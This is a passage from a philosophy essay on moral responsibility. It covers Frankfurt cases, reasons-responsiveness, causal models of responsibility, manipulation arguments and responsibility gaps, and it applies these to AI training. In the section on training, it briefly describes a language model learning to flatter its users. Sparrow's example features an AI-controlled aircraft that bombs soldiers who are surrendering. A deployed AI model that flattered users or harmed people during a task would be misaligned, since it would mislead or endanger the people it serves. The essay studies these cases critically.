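### How Jones passes

With Black standing by, Jones himself does not respond to reasons, because he would have killed Smith whatever reasons he had not to. Fischer and Ravizza therefore ask instead whether the mechanism that produced his action responds to reasons.

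1. What produced the killing was Jones's own deliberation. Black's device played no part in it.
2. To test that deliberation, they hold it fixed and vary the reasons. They leave out any circumstance in which the device takes over, because a different mechanism would then be at work.
3. Suppose Jones had seen the police outside, or learned that Smith had never done him any harm. His deliberation would have recognised these as reasons to stop, so it is regularly receptive.
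4. In at least one such circumstance, perhaps the one with the police, it would have led him to stop. It is therefore weakly reactive.
5. If the mechanism is also his own, Jones had guidance control over the killing, although he could not have done otherwise.

Leaving Black out of the test is reasonable because the test is meant to reveal something about what actually produced the killing, and Black didn't produce it. In the same way, someone who wants to know whether a glass is fragile can ask what would happen if it hit the floor, even if a man is standing by to catch it.

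### Whether one reason is enough

Fischer and Ravizza required only one reaction because they thought the power to react is general. They held that if a mechanism would react to one sufficient reason, the same kind of mechanism can react to any reason it recognises, including the one the person actually ignored.

Their theory depends heavily on this claim. Suppose determinism is true and Kurt steals the lunch knowing that it is wrong. Given the same past and the same laws, he would always have ignored its being wrong. He might have stopped if a teacher had walked in, so he passes the test. But people blame Kurt for ignoring the fact that stealing is wrong, not for how he would have reacted to a teacher. McKenna and Russell have both remarked that it is odd for his reaction to a different reason to prove his control. It can prove this only if it shows that he had the power to react to the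 fact that stealing is wrong.

Fischer and Ravizza considered a hard case for the claim. Brown is addicted to a very pleasant drug called Plezu, and only an unusually strong reason would get him to give it up. His mechanism seems able to react to strong reasons but not to weak ones. Fischer and Ravizza answered that a strong reason would give Brown much more energy or focus, so a different mechanism would then be operating. McKenna objects that they have no basis for saying this because they never explained what makes two mechanisms the same. It is at least as natural to say that Brown has a single mechanism that can react only to strong reasons.

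Ishtiyaque Haji proposes identifying the mechanism by the desire that leads directly to the action, together with the sources of that desire's strength and the person's scheme of values. On this account, a severe addict's desire might give way only to something like the fear of immediate death, so the addict lacks the control that an ordinary person has. This verdict is sensible, but it gives up the idea that one reaction proves a general power.

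The objection seems to me to succeed against that idea, though not against the whole theory.

Fischer and Ravizza could require a mechanism to react to a fair range of reasons and still set a weaker standard for reacting to reasons than for being receptive to them. McKenna mentions a repair of this kind but adds that it would be hard to say how much weaker the standard should be. Perhaps no exact line exists. Someone who would have stopped for a slight reason has more control than someone who would have stopped only to save his life, and may also be more responsible.

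### Whether alternatives come back with the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza say that Jones could not have done otherwise, but that the mechanism that produced his action could have responded differently. A critic may suspect that they have only moved the alternative from Jones to a part of him. That would bring their theory close to the view of Vihvelin and Fara, who think that Jones keeps a general ability to do otherwise.

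Replying to Derk Pereboom in *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) denied that he was offering an "ersatz" kind of alternative. He imagined Brown complaining that it is unfair to blame him for ignoring an incentive if he could not have acted on it. Fischer answered that Brown's choice came from a mechanism with the general power to act on that very incentive, and that it does not matter whether Brown could have used the power given everything else that was true at the time. Fischer placed this view between PAP and the view of R. Jay Wallace, who requires only that a person have such a power when she acts, not that her action come from it.

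He is right that a general power is not an alternative of the kind PAP requires, just as Tim's ability to drive is not one when he is lost in the wilderness. Still, Brown may reply that this is his complaint, because he could not use his power either. Fischer can explain why Jones differs from a man under hypnosis, but the explanation gives no new reason to give up the view that blame is unfair without a real alternative.

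### Making the mechanism one's own

Fischer and Ravizza added the ownership requirement because somebody might install a perfectly good reasons-responsive mechanism in another person's head. They held that a person makes a mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. This has three parts:

- She sees that her choices affect what happens in the world.
- She accepts that other people may fairly direct resentment, gratitude and the other reactive attitudes at her for what she does.
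- She comes to these beliefs in an appropriate way, and not through brainwashing or trickery.

A child who is scolded for breaking a window learns that she broke it, and in time that the scolding was fair. If responsibility requires this kind of learning, it depends on a person's history as well as on her state of mind when she acts. Frankfurt thought that only her state of mind matters.

Andrew Eshleman pointed out in 2001 that the second part has an awkward consequence. A man who never accepts that anyone may fairly blame him would not own his mechanism, so nobody could hold him responsible. But refusing to see oneself as answerable for the harm one does is often a reason for more blame. It might be better to require only that a person be *able* to see herself as answerable, but that would drop Fischer and Ravizza's requirement that she actually take responsibility. Manipulation is also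 a problem, because whoever installs the mechanism in a person might also install the beliefs that make it her own.

Fischer describes responsibility as a gateway to praise and blame. Guidance control makes someone a candidate for them, but whether she deserves either also depends on things like how she came by her values and how hard her desires were to resist.

### Actual causes alone

Pereboom had suggested a simpler reply, telling Brown that his mechanism did respond to a reason, namely the incentive to do what he did. Fischer declined it because Brown was complaining about the incentive he had not acted on.

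Carolina Sartorio's 2016 account deals with both kinds of reason without appealing to mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that an action has more actual causes than philosophers had realised, and that these include the absence of reasons. On this view, Jones killed Smith partly because he wanted him dead and partly because there were no police outside. A man with an irresistible urge to kill would have gone ahead even with the police watching, so their absence did not help cause his action. The two men therefore differ in what actually caused their actions, not only in what they would have done in other circumstances.

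To decide whether an absence was a cause, people usually ask what would have happened without it, so other circumstances seem to matter after all. Sartorio can answer that they only provide evidence, just as dropping one glass may be evidence about another. It is harder to explain how the absence of police can be a cause when Black was there. If the police had come, Black would have made Jones kill Smith anyway, so the killing did not depend on their absence. Sartorio needs an account of causation that allows something to cause a result that would have happened regardless.

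### Frankfurt's case as a causal model

Computer scientists and philosophers have worked out such notions with causal models, which consist of variables and equations that give the value of each variable in terms of others. Beckers (2023) uses a causal model in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* to define responsibility for an outcome. He assumed as little as possible about what an agent is, so that people could apply the definition to AI systems and programmers could build it into them.

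In his version of Frankfurt's case, Jones poisons Smith, who dies. If Jones had not done so, Black would have given him a gun and manipulated him into shooting Smith. There are four variables, each with the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not: JP (Jones poisons Smith), BM (Black manipulates Jones), JS (Jones shoots Smith) and SD (Smith dies). The equations are:

- BM = not JP
- JS = BM
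- SD = JP or JS

JP has no equation because its value comes from outside the model. To find out what would have happened if Jones had not poisoned Smith, one sets JP to 0 and solves the equations again.

| | JP | BM | JS | SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| With JP set to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Smith dies in both rows, so his death did not depend on the poisoning. Beckers therefore uses another definition of cause, which he calls Counterfactual NESS. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". The calculation has three steps:

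1. Find a set of actual facts that guarantees SD = 1 whatever values the other variables take. JP = 1 is enough alone, because "JP or JS" is then true whatever JS is.
2. Check that the set needs JP = 1. Without it the set is empty and guarantees nothing, since Smith lives if JP and JS are both 0. The poisoning is therefore a NESS cause of the death, along the direct path from JP to SD.
3. Check that *not* poisoning Smith would not have caused his death along that same path. In the second row, JS = 1 guarantees the death without any help from JP = 0, which contributes only by the longer path through BM and JS.

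The poisoning therefore caused Smith's death, but Black's inaction (BM = 0) did not. Black's inaction leads only to JS = 0, and no set of conditions that guarantees the death needs to include JS = 0.

Beckers's epistemic condition concerns what the agent believed before acting. There must have been some other action available in the model for which one of these is true:

1. The agent thought that the outcome was more likely given what he did than given the other action.
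2. He thought the outcome was equally likely either way, but that what he did was more likely to *cause* it.

Jones does not know about Black. If he is sure that the poison will kill Smith and that Smith will otherwise live, he gives the death a probability of 1 if he poisons Smith and 0 if he does not. This satisfies the first clause, so Jones is responsible for the death.

Now suppose Jones knows about Black. He then gives Smith's death a probability of 1 whether or not he poisons him, so the first clause fails. But he also knows that poisoning Smith would cause the death. Not poisoning him would not count as a cause, because it leads to the death through BM and JS, and that path includes both ends of the direct path by which poisoning would have caused it. The second clause is therefore satisfied, and Jones is still responsible.

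### Two rival definitions

Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees had proposed a similar definition in 2012, using game theory. Beckers objects to how they handle causes. Their variables stand for strategies, and a single equation links the strategies to the outcome, with no steps in between. In Frankfurt's case, Black's strategy of stepping in if necessary therefore counts as a cause of Smith's death, although Black never did anything.

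Braham and van Hees also ask only whether the agent could have made it less likely that he would *cause* the outcome. Beckers gives a counterexample in which two switches control a bomb. An assassin thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that his partner will turn on the first switch, which is enough to set off the bomb. He turns on the second, which makes the explosion certain. Because of the wiring, turning on his switch counts as a cause only if his partner's stays off, which has a 40 per cent chance. Leaving it off would have counted as a cause if his partner's was on, which has a 60 per cent chance. By turning on his switch, he makes the explosion more likely but himself less likely to be a cause of it, so on their definition he is not responsible. Beckers reasonably concludes that the probability of the outcome has to take priority over the probability of causing it.

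In a 2018 paper, Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner considered only the probability of the outcome. Beckers objects that under their condition, nobody in a firing squad is responsible if every member is sure that the others will shoot, because none of them thinks he is making the prisoner's death more likely. Beckers's second clause is meant to prevent this. It also explains why Jones is responsible when he knows about Black, which their condition cannot do.

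Beckers also rejects Halpern's definition of cause. It requires that the outcome would have been different if the cause had been different while certain other facts stayed as they were, and allows several facts to form a cause together. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C shoots the prisoner only because B didn't. If A had not loaded the gun and B had tried to shoot, C would have held back and the prisoner would have lived. Halpern's definition therefore counts A's loading of the gun as part of a cause of the death even though nobody fired that gun, while Beckers's definition does not.

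Beckers also scores how responsible someone is for an outcome. The score is the amount by which the agent thought he had raised the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which he had raised the probability of causing it, where α is a chosen weight. The Jones who knows nothing of Black scores 1 + α, and the Jones who knows about him scores only α. People probably would not see so large a difference between them, since both men wanted Smith dead and poisoned him. But the score measures responsibility for an outcome, and Beckers leaves blame, which may depend on intentions, for later work.

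### What the model takes for granted

In Beckers's example, Jones could have refrained from poisoning Smith but could not have prevented Smith's death. The example therefore concerns responsibility for a consequence, and a defender of PAP for actions can accept the verdict. Beckers says that the usual version, in which Black would make Jones do the same thing, has the same structure. It does if one variable stands for Jones deciding on his own and another for Black forcing the decision. But the first variable can then be 0 or 1, so Jones might not have decided on his own, and this alternative is the flicker of freedom that Robinson thinks no Frankfurt case can remove. The model shows that Jones's own decision caused the killing even though Black would have ensured it, but it cannot show that Jones lacked every alternative.

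The epistemic condition also refers to another action, but only as something the agent has beliefs about. Jones can satisfy the condition by falsely believing that Smith's life depends on him. This resembles Neil Levy's suggestion that people without real alternatives can be blamed only if they believe they have some.

Beckers gives control much less attention. He lists it as a condition of responsibility but assumes that agents always meet it. He counts an AI system's action as under its control if the action results from the correct operation of its program. Fischer and Ravizza require that whatever produced the action could recognise reasons and respond to them, and a program may run correctly without being able to do either. Beckers's model also leaves out where the value of JP came from, so the equations and the verdict would be the same if somebody had secretly given Jones his wish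 to kill Smith.

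## Manipulated and designed agents, from the 1990s

In Frankfurt's case, Jones has his own reasons for killing Smith. Suppose instead that Black had secretly given him those reasons, together with the ability to weigh them and a wish to act on them. Jones would then meet Frankfurt's condition for responsibility and most of Fischer and Ravizza's, yet many people would hesitate to blame him. Since the 1990s, incompatibilists have built this hesitation into what is probably the strongest objection to accounts of responsibility that ignore alternatives. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, give its general form:

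1. A person whom somebody has manipulated into doing something is not responsible for it.
2. Nothing that matters to responsibility distinguishes her from an ordinary person in a deterministic universe.
3. Therefore ordinary people in a deterministic universe are not responsible for what they do.

Philosophers call a reply hard-line if it rejects step 1 and soft-line if it rejects step 2. Many take the hard line on some examples and the soft line on others.

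### Professor Plum

Derk Pereboom first published his four-case argument in 1995 and has revised it several times. In each case, Professor Plum kills White for selfish reasons and meets the main conditions that compatibilists have proposed for moral responsibility. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, as Frankfurt required. His deliberation would have led him to spare White if his reasons had been different in certain ways, as Fischer and Ravizza required. The desire is not irresistible, and it fits his character, since he is often selfish but sometimes acts morally when little is at stake for him. The cases differ only in the origin of his selfish reasoning. *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life* quotes the versions from his 2014 book.

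In Case 1, a team of neuroscientists can alter Plum's brain at any moment with radio-like technology. Just before Plum starts to think about White, they press a button that makes his reasoning strongly egoistic, knowing that he will then decide to kill White. If they had not pressed it, he would have spared White. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists program Plum at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending this to lead him to kill White in exactly the circumstances he now faces. Otherwise he is like anybody else. Pereboom thinks it would be unprincipled to excuse Plum when the interference came a few seconds before the killing but not when it came forty years before.

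In Case 3, the training practices of Plum's community, rather than neuroscientists, gave him the same habits of reasoning before he was old enough to prevent or change them. Anyone who blames him here but not in Case 2 has to name a difference that justifies the different judgment, and Pereboom thinks there isn't one.

In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe. The past and the laws of nature lead him to the same reasoning and the same decision, without another agent bringing it about. Pereboom argues that this difference doesn't matter, because Plum would seem just as innocent in the first two cases if a machine that had formed by chance, without a designer, had done what the neuroscientists did. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in any of the cases, and that the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in each one.

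If the argument works, it does not bring back the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). Pereboom himself rejects PAP and used the example of Joe's taxes against it. He thinks responsibility requires people to be the source of their actions in a way that determinism rules out, whether or not they have alternatives. He denies Plum basic desert, which means deserving blame just for having knowingly done wrong. Others could still ask Plum why he did it and whether he thought it was right, to help him recognise a bad disposition and try to get rid of it.

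Cases 1 and 2 differ in more than the interval between the manipulation and the murder. In Case 1, the button interferes with Plum when he was about to decide differently. In Case 2, selfishness is simply Plum's character, and he has no other character for anyone to interfere with. A compatibilist could therefore excuse him in Case 1 and blame him from Case 2 on, but would then be blaming a man whom others built to commit a murder.

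### Ernie

Alfred Mele's zygote argument, from his 2006 book *Free Will and Luck*, needs only one example. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the state of her deterministic universe and all its laws, and she works out that if she assembles a particular zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary, it will grow into a man who will bring the event about. She assembles it. The man, Ernie, grows up sane, well informed and unusually self-controlled. Thirty years later he does what Diana planned, because after thinking it over he judges it best. The argument is then:

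1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way any normal zygote does in a deterministic universe.
3. So determinism rules out responsibility.

Mele does not endorse the argument, and counts himself undecided about compatibilism.

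Mickelson objects that the conclusion does not follow from the premises, which may show that nobody in a deterministic universe is responsible, but not that determinism is the reason. She thinks the real reason is luck in what a person is like to begin with. Ernie did not create himself, and that would be true whether or not the laws of nature were deterministic. If she is right, the example threatens responsibility in every universe, and so is as much a problem for libertarians as for compatibilists.

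Examples without determinism support the same conclusion. Suppose that just before a manipulated woman decides to kill, there is a small chance that she will faint instead. She does not faint, and she kills. Her decision was not determined, but she seems no more responsible than if it had been.

Kearns, in *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), denies that the argument threatens compatibilism. De Marco and Cyr report one of his objections as a dilemma. If the manipulation is what takes away Ernie's responsibility, he differs from ordinary people, and step 2 is false. If it isn't, the argument should work equally well with a determined person who was not manipulated, and most readers do not consider such people innocent. An incompatibilist can answer that the manipulation only draws attention to something people overlook in ordinary life, namely that a person's reasons have causes outside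 her. This answer is reasonable, but it means the example makes a claim vivid and does little to prove it.

### Sally, Chuck and the importance of history

Many compatibilists say that Plum and Ernie differ from ordinary people in how they came by their motives. Mele supports the general idea with two imagined killers. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals when he was young but was not wholehearted about it, so he freely set out to become wholehearted, and succeeded. He now stalks and kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on earth when she goes to bed. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists replaces her values with Chuck's but leaves her memory intact. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George, finds that it agrees with everything she now cares about, and kills him that afternoon. Chuck and Sally have much the same values and powers when they kill, but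 many people would blame only Chuck.

A common explanation is that the psychologists bypassed Sally's capacities for controlling her own mind, so she had no chance to examine the new values and reject them. Sally also fails Fischer and Ravizza's ownership requirement, because she never took responsibility for her new way of deliberating. Conditions like these can be negative, ruling out certain histories such as Sally's, or positive, requiring that something has happened, such as a process of growing up. In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), Fischer agrees with Mele that history matters but prefers a positive condition.

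This is a convincing account of Sally, but it does not cover Ernie. Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass, and he could have taken responsibility for how he deliberates as he grew up, as people usually do. The same seems true of Plum in Case 2. A philosopher who relies on history can excuse people whose minds somebody has altered, but must blame people whom somebody designed from the start.

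It is also unclear whether someone deserves praise for acting well after manipulation has improved their values. Suppose the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values, and he then does charitable things he would never have considered before. Some philosophers, including Dana Nelkin, think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. On this view, Chuck deserves praise because he has acquired that ability, while Sally escapes blame because she has lost it. Many others think Chuck deserves no praise, just as Sally deserves no blame.

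### Blaming the victim

Frankfurt denied that history matters. He held that how freely a person acts does not depend "on the origin of the conditions" that lead him to choose. On his view, Sally is as much to blame as Chuck, because the same things go on in her head when she kills as in his.

Michael McKenna defends a gentler version by taking Pereboom's cases in reverse order. An open-minded person who starts with Case 4 should not be sure that Plum is not responsible, because the dispute is about whether determinism excuses people. If no difference between neighbouring cases matters, as Pereboom insists, she should not be sure about Case 1 either. McKenna adds that similar changes happen in real life. Some new parents and religious converts report radical changes in their values that they neither foresaw nor controlled, and it is not obvious that they are less responsible for what they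 did afterwards.

Pereboom replies that someone unsure about Case 4 may regard the question as closed and unanswerable, or may still be looking for considerations that would settle it. He thinks the second attitude is the rational one, and that Case 1 may then be the clearer example that changes her mind. But if she is more confident about ordinary people than about people manipulated by neuroscientists, Case 4 may reasonably change her mind about Case 1 instead.

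Other hard-liners say that manipulation reduces blame without removing it. McKenna suggests that someone like Sally is fully responsible for the killing but responsible for fewer things than Chuck, who also made himself what he is. Montminy and Tinney say that Plum in Case 1 deserves less blame because doing the right thing was harder for him than for most people. In 2011, Patrick Todd argued that if Ernie deserves even slightly less blame because of Diana, then everyone deserves less if determinism is true, and compatibilism is false. Justin Capes and Hannah Tierney answered that a compatibilist can accept some reduction. That seems right, because compatibilists claim only that people could be responsible in a deterministic universe.

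Paul Russell suggests that Ernie is responsible but that Diana has no standing to blame him. This explains part of what is disturbing about the example. It would be outrageous for Diana to reproach Ernie for a murder she arranged, but the victim's family, who did not arrange it, may still have every right to blame him.

### The manipulator's purpose

People may be troubled that somebody used Plum and Ernie. Manipulator-focused views hold that this is why such people are not responsible, or not fully. If so, ordinary people are different even under determinism, because nobody planned what they do. Kadri Vihvelin offers compatibilists a dilemma to put to their opponents: either being someone's tool is a good reason to excuse Plum, in which case it does not apply to ordinary people, or it is a bad reason, and the feeling that he is innocent is not evidence.

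The usual test is to remove the manipulator. Natalie is as kind as Sally was, until an electromagnetic storm over her house changes her values in the same way while she sleeps. She too wakes up and kills her neighbour. If she is as innocent as Sally, the psychologists' purpose cannot be what excuses Sally. Xiaofei Liu has argued that cases like this favour manipulator-focused views over bypassing views. De Marco disagrees in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, and he has a point, since a storm bypasses Natalie's capacities as thoroughly as psychologists would.

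Fischer applies a related test to Ernie in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines that an ordinary couple, John and Mary, conceive Ernie in the usual way. Even if they have specific intentions about what their son will do in thirty years, Fischer thinks those intentions have no bearing on whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. Someone who already has good grounds for compatibilism should therefore not give it up because of Diana. Fischer's example makes it hard to believe that a creator's purpose alone could excuse anybody. Such a purpose does give people someone else to blame, and they may find it difficult to blame two people for one act.

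### What a Humean has to answer

Hume did not think people were excused from blame if education or government had formed their characters. He therefore seems committed to blaming Ernie, and to blaming Plum from Case 2 on. He comes close to saying so in his remarks about the Creator's part in human crimes.

It is less clear whether Plum is to blame in Case 1. If blame requires a settled motive, the button matters a good deal, because Plum is often selfish but would not have been selfish enough to kill without it. The killing is therefore a poor sign of his lasting character. If a passing motive is enough, as Chamberlain thinks, Plum is to blame for the murderous desire he has at that moment, wherever it came from.

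Sally is the harder case for Hume. If her new values last, she will have a settled character that any observer would hate. A Humean can say that values a few hours old have not settled yet, but if she still has them next year, he must say that she is a cruel woman and that people are right to blame her. He can add that for Hume a person is only her passions and dispositions, so the kind woman who went to bed hardly exists any more. Some philosophers do doubt that the woman who wakes up is still Sally. If she is not, it is less unfair to blame her, but the psychologists did something close to killing someone.

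Hume's account also depends on how people feel about such cases after reflection, since he allowed them to correct their feelings for distance and luck. If people who knew all about Diana stopped blaming Ernie, and still didn't blame him after careful thought, a Humean could not dismiss this as a mistake, as Frankfurt could, because on a sentiment-based account responsibility consists only in such feelings. How people react to these stories is therefore better evidence about Hume's theory than about most others.

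### How people judge such cases

In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova gave online participants a version of Mele's story. A goddess called Diane creates the zygote of a man named Bill, knowing for certain that on his thirtieth birthday he will kill his aunt to inherit from her early. In another version, she knows only that there is a 95 per cent chance he will. In a control version, she has nothing to do with his birth. Other participants read the same stories with a good ending, in which Bill gives away his inheritance to create a homeless shelter.

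On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated whether Bill was morally responsible, whether he deserved blame or praise, and whether he deserved punishment or credit. Cova combined the three answers into one score. The table gives the average scores of the 532 people who passed his checks, and the share whose score was above zero.

| | Bill kills his aunt | Bill creates a shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Diane creates him, certain of the result | 1.90 (86%) | 1.66 (91%) |
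| Diane creates him, seeing a 95% chance | 2.23 (96%) | 1.87 (97%) |
| Diane has no part in his birth | 2.73 (98%) | 1.82 (90%) |

Across both endings, 88 per cent of those who read that Diane was certain scored Bill above zero. Her part in his creation lowered his scores for the killing but not for the shelter. Scores did not differ significantly between certainty and a 95 per cent chance, which suggests that determinism was not what bothered people. In a second study, with 1,111 participants, Bill found a wallet containing $500 and either kept or returned it. The designed Bill was scored above zero by 78 per cent.

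Cova also tested a story about upbringing, which Sripada had devised in 2012. A scientist, Dr Z, takes a baby from an orphanage and raises him to want a certain Mrs White dead. The child learns right from wrong, and nobody lies to him about her. He grows up and kills her. Although 82 per cent of participants scored him above zero, his average was 1.29, compared with 2.61 in the version where Dr Z does not carry out the plan. To explain the difference, Cova proposes that people blame someone less if they doubt that the act came from his own deeply held values. They may doubt this more readily about bad acts, because they tend to assume that everyone is good deep down.

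*Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) reports seven experiments on which feature of manipulation reduces blame. In one story, a tourist who wants to kill a man named Cedric drops a pill from a skyscraper into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, and he knocks a table into Cedric. In the comparison story, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than be scalded. People held manipulated agents less responsible, and the reduction was largest when the manipulation bypassed the agents' normal ways of reasoning and forming desires. Purpose also mattered in a study by Adam Feltz, which Murray and Lombrozo recount. A brain tumour reduced responsibility significantly less than a manipulator who acted on purpose did.

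Mele doubts that untrained readers' opinions matter much on this question, and would rather ask people who have thought about it for a long time and are still undecided. But the survey results are encouraging for a Humean, since most respondents continued to blame a man after learning that somebody had designed him to do wrong. The results are not conclusive, because rating sentences in an online survey is quite different from judging a character from Hume's general point of view.

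### Design as covert manipulation

Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that machines are in the position of manipulated people. He begins with companies, which people blame although companies are not conscious. A machine that works out how best to reach a goal seems to qualify for blame on the same terms. It can rank the actions open to it, store information about the world and about its goals, and use a coded notion of harm. Courtenage thinks its design excuses it all the same:

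1. Limiting what someone can do does not excuse him. If X secretly makes sure that Y can only do things that hurt Z, Y is still responsible if hurting Z is what he really wants.
2. Implanting the beliefs and desires from which someone chooses does excuse him, even though he then does what he wants. Robert Kane called this covert non-constraining control.
3. The designers of a machine fix its goal and its way of pursuing it, since otherwise they could not be sure that it would serve their purpose. The beliefs and desires behind its choices therefore come from them.
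4. So a machine is permanently excused, as a covertly manipulated person would be.

Step 1 is consistent with Frankfurt's view. Companies are also designed, but Courtenage thinks only total manipulation excuses an agent, and a company is made up of people whose wills are not part of its design. Its directors can rewrite its policies because of what they have come to believe. A machine's users and developers can change it too, but they are not parts of it.

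He considers two ways a machine might escape. Some of its choices may be random, but its designers decided that it would use randomness and which options it could choose from. It might rewrite its own code, but it would judge each change by standards from its original design.

This last point would excuse people too. A woman who revises her values judges them by standards she already has, and these go back to an upbringing she did not choose. Courtenage avoids excusing her by assuming that people have free will, which Pereboom denies. If Pereboom is right about all four cases, the company's directors are no more morally responsible than its machines. If he is wrong, Courtenage needs to explain why being designed undermines responsibility more than being brought up does. Frankfurt and McKenna would reject Courtenage's argument earlier, at step 2.

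Courtenage concedes that a robot might be responsible for what it does if its design is abstract enough to control it only weakly. He imagines a robot with the general goal of making people happy by being happy itself, which has to learn from people how to do this. He compares it with people, who can be free enough to answer for their lives despite the influence of teachers and others. He does not say how weak the design's control would have to be.

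### Training, programming and upbringing

Training a language model only partly fits this picture of design. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the standards by which people or programs rate the answers. They can specify that the model should refuse to help forge a signature, and they can reward it for refusing. But they do not choose the individual weights, and they discover the model's tendencies largely by testing it.

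Training a model resembles Case 2 in some ways. It changes the weights directly, as the neuroscientists changed Plum's brain, before the model can do anything about it. The main difference is foresight. The neuroscientists intended a particular decision in a particular situation, whereas developers aim at general kinds of behaviour and, unlike Diana, cannot work out in advance what the model will do for each user.

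In other ways training is closer to Case 3. It works through examples and rewards, as a community's practices do, and most of the people who wrote the training text had no plans for any model. But a child raised in a community already has wants of his own and can answer back, and once Plum has grown up he can question what he learned. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its developers can retrain it whenever they like, which gives them more power over it than any community has over its adults.

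Further training may also reverse a tendency that the model already has. This looks more like what the psychologists did to Sally, but the comparison holds only if the model had some capacity to examine its tendencies and reject them. If it had none, there was nothing to bypass, and its position is closer to Ernie's. An instruction that a company adds at the start of a conversation without telling the user is roughly like the button in Case 1, because it changes what the model does in that conversation without changing its weights. Unlike Plum, however, the model has the instruction in its input, where it can affect the answer as any other text can.

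Training can also produce traits that nobody wanted. If the people who rate answers tend to prefer those that agree with them, the model may learn to flatter its users, though its developers never asked for this and may be trying to stop it. If manipulated agents are excused because of the manipulator's purpose, that excuse doesn't cover the flattery, because nobody intended it. Courtenage's argument also fits this case badly, because it relies on designers fixing a machine's goals so that it will do what they want, and here they have failed. He could still appeal to his remark that a machine's choices are all "directly or indirectly an effect" of its design. But parents also indirectly give their children faults they never intended, and few people think this excuses the children.

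On the other views, it makes no difference that the trait was unintended. Pereboom would say that the model controlled neither how it came to flatter nor how it came to refuse forgeries. If bypassing an agent's capacities excuses the agent, an accident of training can bypass a model's capacities as well as a plan can, just as the storm bypassed Natalie's. A Humean, who does not ask where a character came from, would treat the planned refusal and the unplanned flattery alike, asking whether either reveals a motive at all.

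## Responsibility gaps, and whether AI systems could have done otherwise, from 2004

Courtenage excuses machines because their designers control too much of what they do, whereas philosophers first became interested in responsibility for learning machines because the designers seemed to have too little control over them.

### Two arguments for a gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias considered machines that keep learning while people use them. Suppose a delivery robot learns from experience which routes are quickest, and one day it cuts through a playground and hurts a child. Applied to the robot, his argument runs like this:

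1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. The robot's behaviour comes from what it learned in use, not from rules its makers wrote.
3. So neither its makers nor its owner could have predicted or controlled what it did in the playground.
4. So it is unfair to hold any of them responsible for the injury.

Matthias thought people were unlikely to give up such machines, so they would face a responsibility gap that the usual ways of assigning responsibility could not close. Step 2 does not quite fit language models, because most of them stop learning when training ends, but their developers still cannot foresee everything the models will do.

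Robert Sparrow made a related argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an aircraft, controlled by an advanced AI system, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. If a human pilot had done this, people would call it a war crime.

1. An army can fight justly only if somebody is responsible for the deaths it causes.
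2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the army of the risks. The more autonomous the aircraft is, the less its choices reflect their program, and blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because he did not choose the target and could not have predicted the choice.
4. The aircraft cannot be responsible, because nobody could punish it.
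5. So nobody is responsible, and armies should not use such weapons.

### Whether there is a gap

Both arguments depend on how much foresight blame requires. The robot's makers could not have predicted the playground accident, but they knew a robot that picks its own routes might pick a dangerous one. People blame a violent drunk for his earlier decision to drink, and they could likewise blame the makers for releasing the robot without teaching it to keep away from children. Matthias can reply that this makes them responsible for releasing the robot, not for everything it did later. If they tested it carefully and it is safer than a van, they may not be to blame for releasing it either.

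In that case the injury may be an accident, as when a well-made tyre bursts. Nobody is to blame, and few people would call this a responsibility gap. Sparrow's example is more troubling because the bombing looks like a crime, but only to somebody who thinks the aircraft chose to kill those soldiers, roughly as a pilot might have.

Sven Nyholm denied in 2018 that machines act on their own in this way. In a passage that Christian List (2024) quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?*, Nyholm described them as partners in "human–robot collaborations", in which humans start, supervise and manage the machine's work. On this view, people should look for the responsible party among the human partners, which is good advice, but they may not find one. If an officer has taken every reasonable precaution in supervising his soldiers and one of them commits a crime, people blame the soldier. If the soldier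 is a machine, it therefore matters whether the machine had a choice.

### List's three conditions

List thinks that some AI systems may well have one. He defines free will by three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** the system acts toward goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it sometimes has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to what it does.

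List therefore sides with defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). He even thinks Luther could have recanted, though only by abandoning his values, which Luther was unwilling to do.

To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List asks how best to explain its behaviour. He takes this method from Daniel Dennett, who used the term "intentional stance" for treating something as having beliefs and desires in order to predict it. List adds that if attributing a capacity to a system explains its behaviour well, that is evidence that the capacity is real, just as physicists have evidence for gravity because it explains how things move.

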